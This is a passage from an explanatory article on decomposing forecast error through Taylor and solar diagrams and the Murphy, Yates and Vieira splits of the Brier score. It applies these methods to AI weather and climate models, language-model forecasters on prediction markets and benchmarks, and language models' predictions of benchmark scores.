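The diagram omits bias because we subtract both means before drawing it. The shifted forecaster is 8.66 points too high on every task but lies exactly on the reference point, as a perfect forecaster would. Persistence also lies much closer to the reference point than the misordered forecaster does, at 0.17 compared with 0.61. Their full errors differ much less, at 0.52 and 0.61, because persistence has a large bias and the misordered forecaster has none.

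In *An integrated approach for the evaluation of quantitative soil maps*, Wadoux, Walvoort and Brus (2022) demonstrated the problem with an artificial soil map and nine altered copies. They made one copy by adding 1 to every cell and another by averaging each cell with its neighbours. On the Taylor diagram, the first copy coincides with the original map, while the smoothed copy lies a short distance away. But the first copy has a root mean squared error of 1 and a skill of 0.36, while the smoothed copy has an error of 0.24 and a skill of 0.96.

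A Taylor diagram can be made to show bias in several ways. Taylor suggested attaching a line to each point, as long as the bias and at right angles to the line that joins the point to the reference point. The distance from the reference point to the far end of the attached line is then the full root mean squared error. For the original forecaster, whose point is 0.50 from the reference point, an attached line of length 0.35 ends 0.61 from it. Wadoux and colleagues note that these lines soon overlap when there are many points. One can instead colour each point by its bias, but Wadoux and colleagues warn that readers may still misinterpret the diagram, presumably because they look first at how close a point is to the reference. *Taylor Diagrams*, Shea's guide for the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, mentions the option of adding the percentage bias to the diagram.

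Wadoux and colleagues recommend adding a second graph, the solar diagram. Its horizontal axis is the bias and its vertical axis is the centred error, both divided by σo. The squares of the bias and the centred error add up to the MSE, so the distance from the origin is the root mean squared error divided by σo. Skill is 1 minus the square of that distance, and a semicircle at distance 1 marks zero skill. Wadoux and colleagues subtract predictions from observations, so forecasts that are too high on average appear on the left.

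On this graph, the three tied forecasters lie on one semicircle, 0.61 from the origin. The shifted forecaster is at the far left, the misordered forecaster is at the top, and the original is between them. Persistence is inside the semicircle, on the right.

The solar diagram doesn't show spread and correlation separately, because it combines them into one centred error. A point at height 0.5 could belong to forecasts with perfect correlation and half the right spread, or to forecasts with r = 0.87 and the best spread for that correlation. Shaded bands show only the lowest correlation that a point could have. An older version, the target diagram, also gives the centred error a sign to show whether the forecasts vary more or less than the outcomes. Wadoux and colleagues dropped the sign because it can put two maps of nearly equal quality far apart.

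Both diagrams need forecast–outcome pairs. To compare data sets of different sizes, Chen and colleagues propose a Wasserstein–Taylor diagram, which replaces r with the correlation between the two sets after sorting each from low to high. It can check whether a model produces the right range of wind speeds, but not whether individual forecasts are right. Forecasts of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 for the five tasks would be in exactly the wrong order, with an r of −1, but after sorting they would match the outcomes perfectly.

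### Why the nearest point can have too little spread

Readers naturally take the point nearest the reference as the best forecast. With the correlation fixed, a forecaster can move only along a straight line from the origin, outwards by exaggerating differences between cases and inwards by understating them. The shortest path from the reference point to this line meets it at a right angle, at distance r from the origin, which is the geometric form of the best-spread result, σf = rσo. The original forecaster is already there, so the origin, the forecast point and the reference point form a right-angled triangle.

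Murphy's conditional bias also appears here. It is the squared distance along the line between a forecaster's actual position and the nearest possible one.

(E/σo)² = (1 − r²) + (r − σf/σo)²

Halving the spread of the earlier forecaster with r = 0.5, for example, moves the point from 1 to 0.87 away from the reference.

Wadoux and colleagues shifted one copy of their artificial soil map by 20 cells in each direction, which kept its full variation but put it in the wrong place. In another copy, they replaced every value above the lowest quarter with the mean, so about three-quarters of the map had the same value. The correlations were similar, 0.72 for the shifted map and 0.69 for the mostly uniform one. But the mostly uniform map lies slightly nearer the reference point on the diagram, at a distance of about 0.74 compared with 0.78.

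The same difficulty arises with real climate models. *Taylor Diagram Primer* (Taylor, 2005) compares eight models of annual rainfall around the world. Models A and C have about the same centred error, but model A's standard deviation matches the observed 2.9 mm a day, while model C's is only 2.3. Model A also has a slightly higher correlation. A scientist who wants realistic contrasts between wet and dry regions would choose A, but could not make that choice from the centred errors alone.

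Taylor therefore suggested scores that always favour the right spread. With s for the standard-deviation ratio and r₀ for the highest correlation that anyone could achieve, one of them is

Score = 4(1 + r) / [(s + 1/s)²(1 + r₀)]

For any fixed correlation above −1, this score is highest when s = 1. If r₀ is 1, the original forecaster scores 0.91. Stretching the forecasts until they vary as much as the outcomes raises the score to 0.93, even though the point's distance from the reference grows from 0.50 to 0.52. A second version of the score gives correlation more weight, and Taylor found that switching versions reversed the order of two of the Indian rainfall models. He concluded that how to weight spread against correlation depends on the application and is partly subjective.

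### AI climate models on the diagram

Climate scientists already use Taylor diagrams to judge AI models. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) plot two families of AI climate model beside conventional, physics-based ones. One, ACE2 from the research institute Ai2, was trained entirely on past weather data. The other, Google's NeuralGCM, combines physical equations with learned components.

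For average rainfall around the world in March to May, ACE2 lay close to the reference point, with nearly the right spread and a high correlation. NeuralGCM-evap, a version of NeuralGCM, had a standard-deviation ratio of about 1.2 and a correlation of about 0.6. By the law of cosines, its distance from the reference point is about 1.0, so its centred error was about as large as that of a map with the same rainfall everywhere. The conventional models were scattered between the two. ACE2 had trained on data from 1940 to 2020, so its closeness to the reference point does not show how well it would do in an unfamiliar climate.

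In a separate comparison, Pallotta and colleagues mapped how much rainfall varies over the year in each place. NeuralGCM-precip had the standard-deviation ratio nearest to 1, at 1.17, but its correlation with the observed map was only 0.24. ACE2's ratio was much too high, at 1.56, but its correlation was 0.84. A reader who compared only the ratios would have preferred NeuralGCM-precip, even though ACE2 matched the observed pattern much better.

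### AI weather models that smooth too much

AI weather models often have the opposite fault, too little variation, because training on squared error makes them blur whatever they cannot predict. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examines ten AI weather models and attributes most of the missing fine detail to the training objective, although others have often blamed the design of particular networks.

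In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the incentive to blur. They split each weather map into waves of different lengths, using spherical harmonics, the wave patterns that fit on a sphere. Each wavelength has its own forecast variance, outcome variance and correlation. The squared error is the sum of the contributions from each wavelength, so each wavelength in effect has its own Taylor triangle. If σf, σo and r now refer to a single wavelength, its contribution is the last two terms of the MSE form, which are the amplitude error, (σf − σo)², and the loss from imperfect correlation, 2σfσo(1 − r). A model can reduce the second term by forecasting weaker waves, so Subich and colleagues replaced σfσo with the larger of the two variances.

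Adjusted squared error = (σf − σo)² + 2 max(σf², σo²)(1 − r)

Weakening the waves below their real strength no longer reduces the second term, and it increases the first. As a simple illustration using the five tasks, ordinary centred squared error is lower for the original forecasts (50) than for the stretched ones (53.6). The adjusted version reverses the order, with 57.2 for the original forecasts and 53.6 for the stretched ones.

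For weather maps, separating the wavelengths is essential. Subich and colleagues warn that if a model is trained on the adjusted error of the whole map, exaggerated broad features might mask missing fine detail. A single Taylor point for the whole map could also mask the missing detail, because the broad features account for most of the variance. Taylor had suggested plotting different scales separately.

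Subich and colleagues tested the new objective on GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They continued training an already trained version on data from 2016 to 2021, first on single six-hour steps and eventually on three-day forecasts. This took 26.2 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch. They then tested it on data from 2022.

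Before the extra training, GraphCast's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variance in waves about 1,250 km long, and more in shorter ones. The extra training removed this steady loss of fine detail, but in long forecasts it made waves shorter than about 160 km too strong. The paper summarises the result as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the first figure is the wavelength at which blurring begins, and the second is the one at which excess noise begins.

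Tropical cyclones show the practical difference. Both versions of GraphCast placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Across the cyclones of summer 2022, the retrained version largely removed the extra weakness of the original's storms and predicted their positions just as accurately.

Extra training could have caused some of these gains, so Subich and colleagues also retrained GraphCast with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. Both versions still blurred fine detail, which is good evidence that the new objective made the forecasts sharper. The evidence for better overall accuracy is weaker. They scored groups of nine forecasts that started at different times but predicted the same moment, using a measure where lower is better. For temperature about 1.5 km up, five days ahead, the score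 fell from 0.691 to 0.653 with the new objective, but retraining with ordinary squared error also lowered it to 0.664. The score for wind at the same height did not improve. Short-range rainfall forecasts became worse, perhaps because rain is patchy and never negative, so waves describe it poorly.

Other studies have found that sharper forecasts can be somewhat less accurate. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, used the same objective to train a model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. On its own, the objective could slightly increase the root mean squared error. Combined with a second change to the objective, it gave an error very similar to that of ordinary training, with much more realistic detail. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) used wavelets, which are short, localised waves, for a similar purpose.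 Its forecasts had more realistic variation across a broader range of scales, but the model trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower root mean squared error at individual surface stations.

Blurring does not always change which model looks best. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that imitate the climates of planets outside the solar system, scored models with both ordinary and adjusted error. The adjusted errors were 9% to 14% higher for every method, and the rankings were nearly the same. Squared error is less fair when one model blurs and the other does not, as when an AI model is compared with a physics-based one. GraphCast's developers therefore repeated their comparison with the best amount of blurring applied, to check that its advantage did not come from smoothness alone.

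## How are probability forecasts split, and what has this shown about AI forecasters?

Unlike a forecast of 5 mm of rain, a forecast of a 30% chance of rain can't exactly match the outcome, because it either rains or stays dry. To score such forecasts, we code the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then calculate the mean squared error as before. This is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it doesn't.

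If the true chance of rain is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster gains nothing on average by exaggerating or hedging. Even then the expected score is q(1 − q), which is zero only when rain is certain or impossible.

### Why good probability forecasts can have a low correlation

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average outcome at each forecast value then equals that value, so the covariance of forecasts and outcomes (the average product of their differences from their means) equals the variance of the forecasts.

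r = σf²/(σfσo) = σf/σo

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on half the days and 70% on the other half, and is perfectly calibrated. It rains on half of all days, so σo is 0.5. The forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, so r is only 0.4. If the forecaster's probabilities were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, r would be 0.58. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can reach an r of 1 only by giving every event a probability of 0 or 1 and always being right.

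An r of 0.4 would be poor for forecasts of tomorrow's temperature, but for yes/no events it may be the best anyone could do with the available information. Calibrated forecasts have the best spread, so their skill relative to always forecasting the average outcome is r², or 0.16 in this case.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's split of 1973 groups the forecasts by their value. Here are 20 invented forecasts.

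| Forecast | Number of questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40% |

Let group k contain nₖ of the N forecasts, all with the value fₖ, and let ōₖ be the share of the group's events that happened. Because the forecast is constant within the group, the group's mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the outcomes. When outcomes are 0 or 1, that variance is ōₖ(1 − ōₖ).

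Squared error in group k = (fₖ − ōₖ)² + ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

The Brier score is the average of this over the groups, weighted by group size. The second term splits again, because the variance of all the outcomes, ō(1 − ō), is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them.

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

These terms are the reliability, the resolution and the uncertainty. For the 20 forecasts, they give 0.1875 = 0.0075 − 0.06 + 0.24.

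Despite its name, the reliability term measures an error, and zero is best. The forecaster in this example was too extreme at both ends, because events forecast at 10% happened 20% of the time and those forecast at 90% happened 80% of the time. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall 40%, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by saying 40% every time.

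Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, interprets poor reliability as systematic mistakes and resolution as information. The example forecaster could remove the reliability error by saying 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90%, but could raise resolution only by learning more about the events. Pohle extended the split to many other kinds of forecast and applied it to a survey of American professional economic forecasters. Their forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than their forecasts for the current quarter. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and attributed the drop in accuracy to a lack of resolution.

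Forecasters use many different probabilities, so analysts usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The three terms then don't add up exactly to the Brier score, because forecasts within a bin differ. With few forecasts in each bin, chance alone can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

### Splits that need no bins

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates split the Brier score without grouping the forecasts.

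Brier score = σf² + σo² − 2 × covariance + bias²

For yes/no events, the covariance is ō(1 − ō) times the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average forecast for events that didn't. In the example, these averages are 57.5% and 24.2%, so the covariance is 0.24 × 0.333 = 0.08.

Yates advised forecasters to minimise the variance that remains once they have used their ability to tell events from non-events. He warned against reading the first term as a reason to vary forecasts as little as possible, because somebody who always gives the same probability has no variance but also no covariance.

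Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rewrites the split so that no term can be negative.

Brier score = (σf − σo)² + 2(σfσo − covariance) + bias²

Vieira calls the first two terms variance mismatch and covariance deficit. Since the covariance is rσfσo, this is exactly the three-term split of the MSE, applied to outcomes of 0 and 1. Vieira presents it as a clear statement that a perfect forecast requires the right mean, the right variance and a correlation of 1.

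But Vieira also concludes that forecasters should match the variability of their forecasts to that of the outcomes, which is wrong for anyone who can't predict perfectly. If a set of probabilities is unbiased, its variance can match that of yes/no outcomes only if every forecast is 0 or 1. The table shows what happens when the example forecaster says 20%, 40% and 80% instead.

| | Original forecasts | Recalibrated forecasts |
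|---|---|---|
| **Murphy's split (1973)** | | |
| Reliability | 0.0075 | 0 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| **Yates's split** | | |
| Variance of forecasts | 0.107 | 0.060 |
| Variance of outcomes | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Twice the covariance (subtracted) | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Squared bias | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Vieira's rearrangement** | | |
| Variance mismatch | 0.027 | 0.060 |
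| Covariance deficit | 0.160 | 0.120 |
| Squared bias | 0.001 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | **0.1875** | **0.1800** |

Recalibration improves the forecasts but more than doubles the variance mismatch. Murphy's skill form avoids this problem because its conditional bias falls from 0.028 to zero.

The choice of split depends on the question. Murphy's 1973 split shows how far to trust a forecast of 90%, but it needs enough forecasts near each value. Yates's split works with any set of probabilities and shows how much higher the forecasts were for events that happened than for events that did not. Vieira's version puts probability forecasts in the same terms as forecasts of temperature or test scores, but the variance mismatch is not a fault to eliminate.

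### The bias–information–noise model

These splits are identities, so they hold for any set of forecasts and outcomes. The bias–information–noise model, which Ville Satopää, Philip Tetlock and two co-authors published in 2021, instead relies on statistical assumptions that could be false. In this model, an event happens if a hidden, normally distributed quantity is above a threshold. The forecaster receives an imperfect signal about this quantity and turns it into a probability. Bias is a constant shift in the signal that makes events seem too likely or too unlikely. Information, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much the signal varies with the hidden quantity. Noise is variation in the signal that is unrelated to the event.

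None of the three can be read directly from the data. Random noise widens the spread of the forecasts and lowers their correlation with the outcomes, so it would affect two terms of the MSE split. The model is meant to separate noise from a lack of information by finding the values that best fit two groups' forecasts of the same events.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Satopää and Tetlock, used the model to study how training rewards affect AI forecasters (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026). They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different one of five scoring rules. All five are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, but they penalize errors differently. The logarithmic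 rule is especially harsh on confident mistakes. Of two rules from the beta family, one concentrates on low probabilities and the other on probabilities near 50%.

Turtel and colleagues then tested each copy on 965 further questions, with five answers to each. The last three columns give the estimated contributions to the improvement over the untrained model, as percentages of that model's Brier score. A negative number means the copy got worse in that respect.

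| Training reward | Brier score | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.1677 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta, near 50% | 0.1731 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

The contributions for the Brier reward add up to 9.9%, but the Brier score fell by 11.4%. The figures differ because the contributions add up to the change implied by the fitted model, which is slightly different from the observed change.

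Reduced bias contributed the most to the improvement under every reward, though only narrowly under the last. After training, the copies gave low probabilities much more often. Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved as yes, so a large part of the improvement probably came from learning that most events in such questions don't happen. Always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204.

The copies trained with the logarithmic and Brier rewards had nearly the same score, but the logarithmic reward helped more by reducing noise and the Brier reward more by adding information. To check this, Turtel and colleagues trained three copies with each reward. The small difference in score reversed, with the logarithmic reward now slightly better (an average of 0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier reward), but the sources of improvement still differed. Compared with the logarithmic reward, the Brier reward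 gained 2.5% through information but lost 2.3% through noise and 1.2% through bias.

The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, did not show this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, and it averaged 0.7395 for both rewards. Extra noise may have cancelled the benefit of extra information. There are also theoretical reasons not to rely on the AUC alone. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) shows that the closely related Gini score weights errors in a way that depends on the forecasts under test, so it can rank forecasters differently from the discrimination term in Murphy's split.

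Some of the noise presumably comes from errors a model repeats each time it answers a question, such as giving too much weight to an irrelevant detail. Averaging repeated answers would not remove this part. Taking the median of five answers improved the untrained model's score by 0.0073, but improved the score of the copy trained with the last reward by only 0.0030, even though that copy had the highest estimated noise.

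The study covers one model and one set of questions, and it used a single training run for most rewards. The copies' average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens (pieces of words), so they did not all use the same amount of computing.

### AI forecasts on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models only the text of 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the market Polymarket. The models couldn't search for news. The reference forecast was the base rate, the share of questions in the period that resolved as yes.

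On questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, Anthropic's four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate, which gives them a skill of between 0.11 and 0.15. The larger of Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models was about as accurate as the base rate, and the smaller was worse. Newer Claude models weren't better forecasters than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The results are weak evidence of how well current systems forecast, because all six models date from 2024 or 2025 and didn't search for news, as forecasting systems normally do. They are more useful for illustrating the split, which Li and colleagues calculated for Opus in two periods.

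| | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The later questions were easier to score well on, because their uncertainty was 0.018 lower. That drop is larger than the 0.014 improvement in Opus's Brier score, so the improvement doesn't show better forecasting. Opus was better calibrated on the later questions but worse at telling events from non-events, and its skill was slightly lower. One possible reason is that it remembered some of the earlier outcomes from its training data. However, the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap for both reliability and resolution.

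Li and colleagues treat the later questions as new to all four Claude models, but by their own figures, at least 480 of the 1,152 later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training cutoff of January 2026. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

The models also tended to miss the same questions. Among the Claude models, the correlation between one model's squared errors and another's averaged 0.53 on the earlier questions and 0.75 on the later ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared hedging near the base rate. Such hedging could produce a high correlation by itself, since two forecasters who always say 30% have squared errors with a correlation of exactly 1, even though their forecasts use no information about the individual questions.

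The base rate is an easy reference to beat, and the market price is much harder. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes scoring AI forecasters by their edge, which is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. Both scores cover the same questions, so their uncertainty terms cancel.

Edge = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − forecaster's reliability)

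Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report reliability and resolution figures for forecasters named after well-known AI models, but the forecasters are simulated and the names are placeholders, so the figures are not evidence about those models. Two of the simulated forecasters beat the simulated market by similar margins in different ways. The market had a reliability error of 0.0079 and a resolution of 0.0581. One forecaster had a higher resolution, 0.0653, which outweighed its worse reliability error of 0.0107. The other had almost the same resolution as the market, 0.0587, but a better reliability error of 0.0051.

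The simulation also shows that binning can matter when differences are small. A third simulated forecaster had an edge of 0.0041, but its binned components add up to only 0.0010 because forecasts within each of the ten bins differed.

### Ratings of a model's own answers

An AI model's confidence in its answer can also be scored as a forecast, because the answer is either correct or not. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, the effort the question took and the model's ability to handle it.

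They converted the ratings into rough probabilities of success, treating high effort as a low probability, and applied Murphy's 1973 split. Averaged across models, effort had the lowest reliability error and the highest resolution on both standard and hard tasks. Confidence had reasonable resolution but a much higher reliability error, mostly because the models were too optimistic.

The result for resolution is stronger than the one for reliability. An effort rating of 7 out of 10 isn't a probability, so the reliability error depends on how one converts it. Resolution depends only on which answers share a rating, so it would be the same under any conversion that gives different ratings different probabilities. Ratings of how pleasant a task was also had a low reliability error, but only because they stayed close to the average.

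Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether such ratings help a model decide when not to answer. On hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the tasks it answered rose to 32.2%, or to 35.2% if it first considered its confidence and 39.4% if it first considered the effort. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors of failure than effort was.

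### Leaks, copying and lucky bets

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that many tests of AI forecasters are hard to trust. Researchers often ask models about events that have already happened and try to withhold anything published after the supposed forecast date, but the answer can still leak. If a benchmark of resolved questions asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were similarly trivial. Search engines also return pages with the wrong dates, and models sometimes know about events after their stated training cutoff. Leaked answers raise the resolution term in Murphy's split, and the split can't separate them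 from real foresight.

A model may also copy human forecasts that it finds online, which makes it circular to claim that it matches human forecasters. Or it may win through a lucky bet. For example, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a forecaster who treated one result as certain was likely to do either extremely well or very badly on all of them together. If many models take part, the winner may be one that was overconfident and lucky.

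Paleka and colleagues also criticise the measures themselves. They describe a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, who include the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won when each was given a 10% chance. Murphy's split resolves this objection by measuring resolution separately from calibration. The second forecaster has a reliability error of 0.0005, but a resolution of 0.0019 compared with the first forecaster's zero, so the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085.

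The Brier score has its own weakness when a test mixes rare events with even chances. Suppose half the questions are about events with a 5% chance and half are coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives each coin toss 50% scores 0.125. One who gives each rare event 5% but lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score of about 0.099. Calculated separately for the rare events and the coin tosses, skill is 1 and 0 for the first forecaster and 0 and 0.4 for the second.

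Live tournaments avoid some of these problems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series called FutureEval in which AI bots and professional human forecasters predict future events. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose its ten-bot team using one set of questions and compared the team with the professionals on another. It also gave some related questions less weight in the bots' own contest, but not in the comparison with the professionals. The bots could still have read market prices elsewhere. The professionals had three days to forecast each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, so the bots may have had more recent news.

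Copying remains a concern on ForecastBench, another live benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares AI systems with people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. On some questions, the AI systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they received, and that none had reliably beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants. The AI systems could therefore have done at least as well by copying the price, although this doesn't prove that they copied it.

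The latest FutureEval results suggest that the best bots are now close to the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). For a yes/no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability their team gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. Their score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer.

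A single score like this can't show whether the bots caught up by correcting systematic mistakes or by finding more information. Individuals were also less evenly matched than teams, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, so combining forecasts did not make up for including weaker bots.

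## Which numbers in an AI evaluation report can be split this way?

The split requires forecasts paired with outcomes, so it can't be applied to a table of accuracies from an AI evaluation report alone. We could treat the accuracies as outcomes, or as forecasts of how well the model will work for its users, but in either case the table lacks the other half of each pair.

### What makes a pair usable

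The split requires a forecast and an outcome for each case, both in the same unit. The forecaster must have settled on the forecast without seeing the outcome, and the test must not have changed between the two. Both the forecasts and the outcomes must also vary across the set, because the correlation r is undefined if either standard deviation is zero.

Real forecasts often fail one of these conditions. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. Four of the forecasts were benchmark scores in per cent. Another was the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The revenue error is in dollars, so it cannot be averaged with the benchmark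 errors, which are in percentage points.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk rating in each of four categories. OpenAI dropped one category, persuasion, during the year, so that forecast has no outcome. The other three ratings all rose. The forecasts for those three were 60%, 30% and 65%, which give a Brier score of 0.26. Their correlation with the outcomes is undefined because the outcomes were all the same.

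Four kinds of pair could meet the conditions.

| Pair | Bias | Spread | Correlation | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and later benchmark scores | Forecasters expect too much or too little progress | They exaggerate or understate differences between benchmarks | They know which benchmarks will have high scores | The test changes, or benchmarks use different units |
| Predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour | Forecasters expect too much or too little misbehaviour | They exaggerate or understate differences between kinds of misbehaviour | They know which kinds will be common | Few developers publish predictions |
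| Automated and human grades of the same answers | The automated grader is too lenient or too strict | Its grades vary too much or too little | It prefers the answers that people prefer | Reports give only an agreement rate, or the graders use different scales |
| Benchmark score and performance in use | The benchmark makes models look better or worse than they are | It exaggerates or understates differences between models | Models that score well also work well | Nobody has measured performance in use in the same unit |

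OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates are an example of the second kind. The other three need a closer look, because published figures often cover only part of the split.

### Predicting a score from a description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can predict a benchmark score before anyone runs the benchmark. It uses 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task and the test conditions, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Other language models then predicted the score from the description.

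The results below come from papers published in two periods. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, in points. The baseline always predicts the actual average of the scores.

| Forecaster | MAE, 2023–24 | r, 2023–24 | MAE, 2025 | r, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.4 | – | 23.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 0.69 | 14.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.40 | 19.6 | 0.41 |
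| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.5 | 0.40 | 21.4 | 0.39 |

(The 0.62 is odd, because GPT-5's r is at least 0.66 in every subgroup that Park and colleagues report for 2025. It may be a misprint.)

These results include only one of the three quantities in the split, the correlation. From r we can calculate potential skill, which is 0.48 for GPT-5 on the earlier results and 0.16 for both Qwen models. Although the two Qwen models have the same correlation, their errors differ by almost four points, and the older model did worse than the constant baseline. Bias or a poor choice of spread probably explains most of that difference, and a linear correction might remove it. The main results don't give the average forecast or the standard deviations, so we can't tell which it is. Park and colleagues have released their data, so others could work it out.

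The mean absolute error can't replace the mean squared error in this calculation. Squaring the ratio of GPT-5's mean absolute error to the baseline's gives a skill of 1 − (14.7/21.4)² = 0.53, which is impossible because skill against the average outcome can't exceed r², or 0.48. GPT-5's root mean squared error on the earlier results must have been at least 15.5 points, higher than its mean absolute error of 14.7.

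Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in forecasts of accuracy scores. In 34 of them, the forecaster had relied too much on the score from random guessing. In another 32, it had underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several reasoning steps. The first error would usually make a forecast too low, and the second would make it too high. If so, the errors would partly cancel in the bias, and their main effect would be to lower the correlation.

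In a pilot, seven doctoral students also predicted 20 accuracy scores each from the same descriptions. Their mean absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score, and r was 0.403. Even after the best linear correction, their forecasts would have had only 16% less squared error than the average score. GPT-5 had a smaller error on the same questions, but the pilot was too small to establish how well experts in general would do.

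The results were already public, so the forecaster might have seen them. With its ordinary web search, GPT-5 could identify about 70% of the source papers, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. They also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before outside search engines had indexed the papers. On these results, GPT-5 with web search had an error of 14.1 points and an r of 0.78, while using the average score as the forecast gave an error of 25.5 points. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was not just remembering published results.

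One of their experiments produced forecasts but no actual scores to pair them with. They changed the number of answer options in 50 descriptions from 2 to 20, and the predicted scores fell by an average of 15.6 points. A drop is plausible because a guess is less likely to be correct when there are more options, but nobody ran the altered tests to check the size of the drop.

### Forecasts of progress that have since resolved

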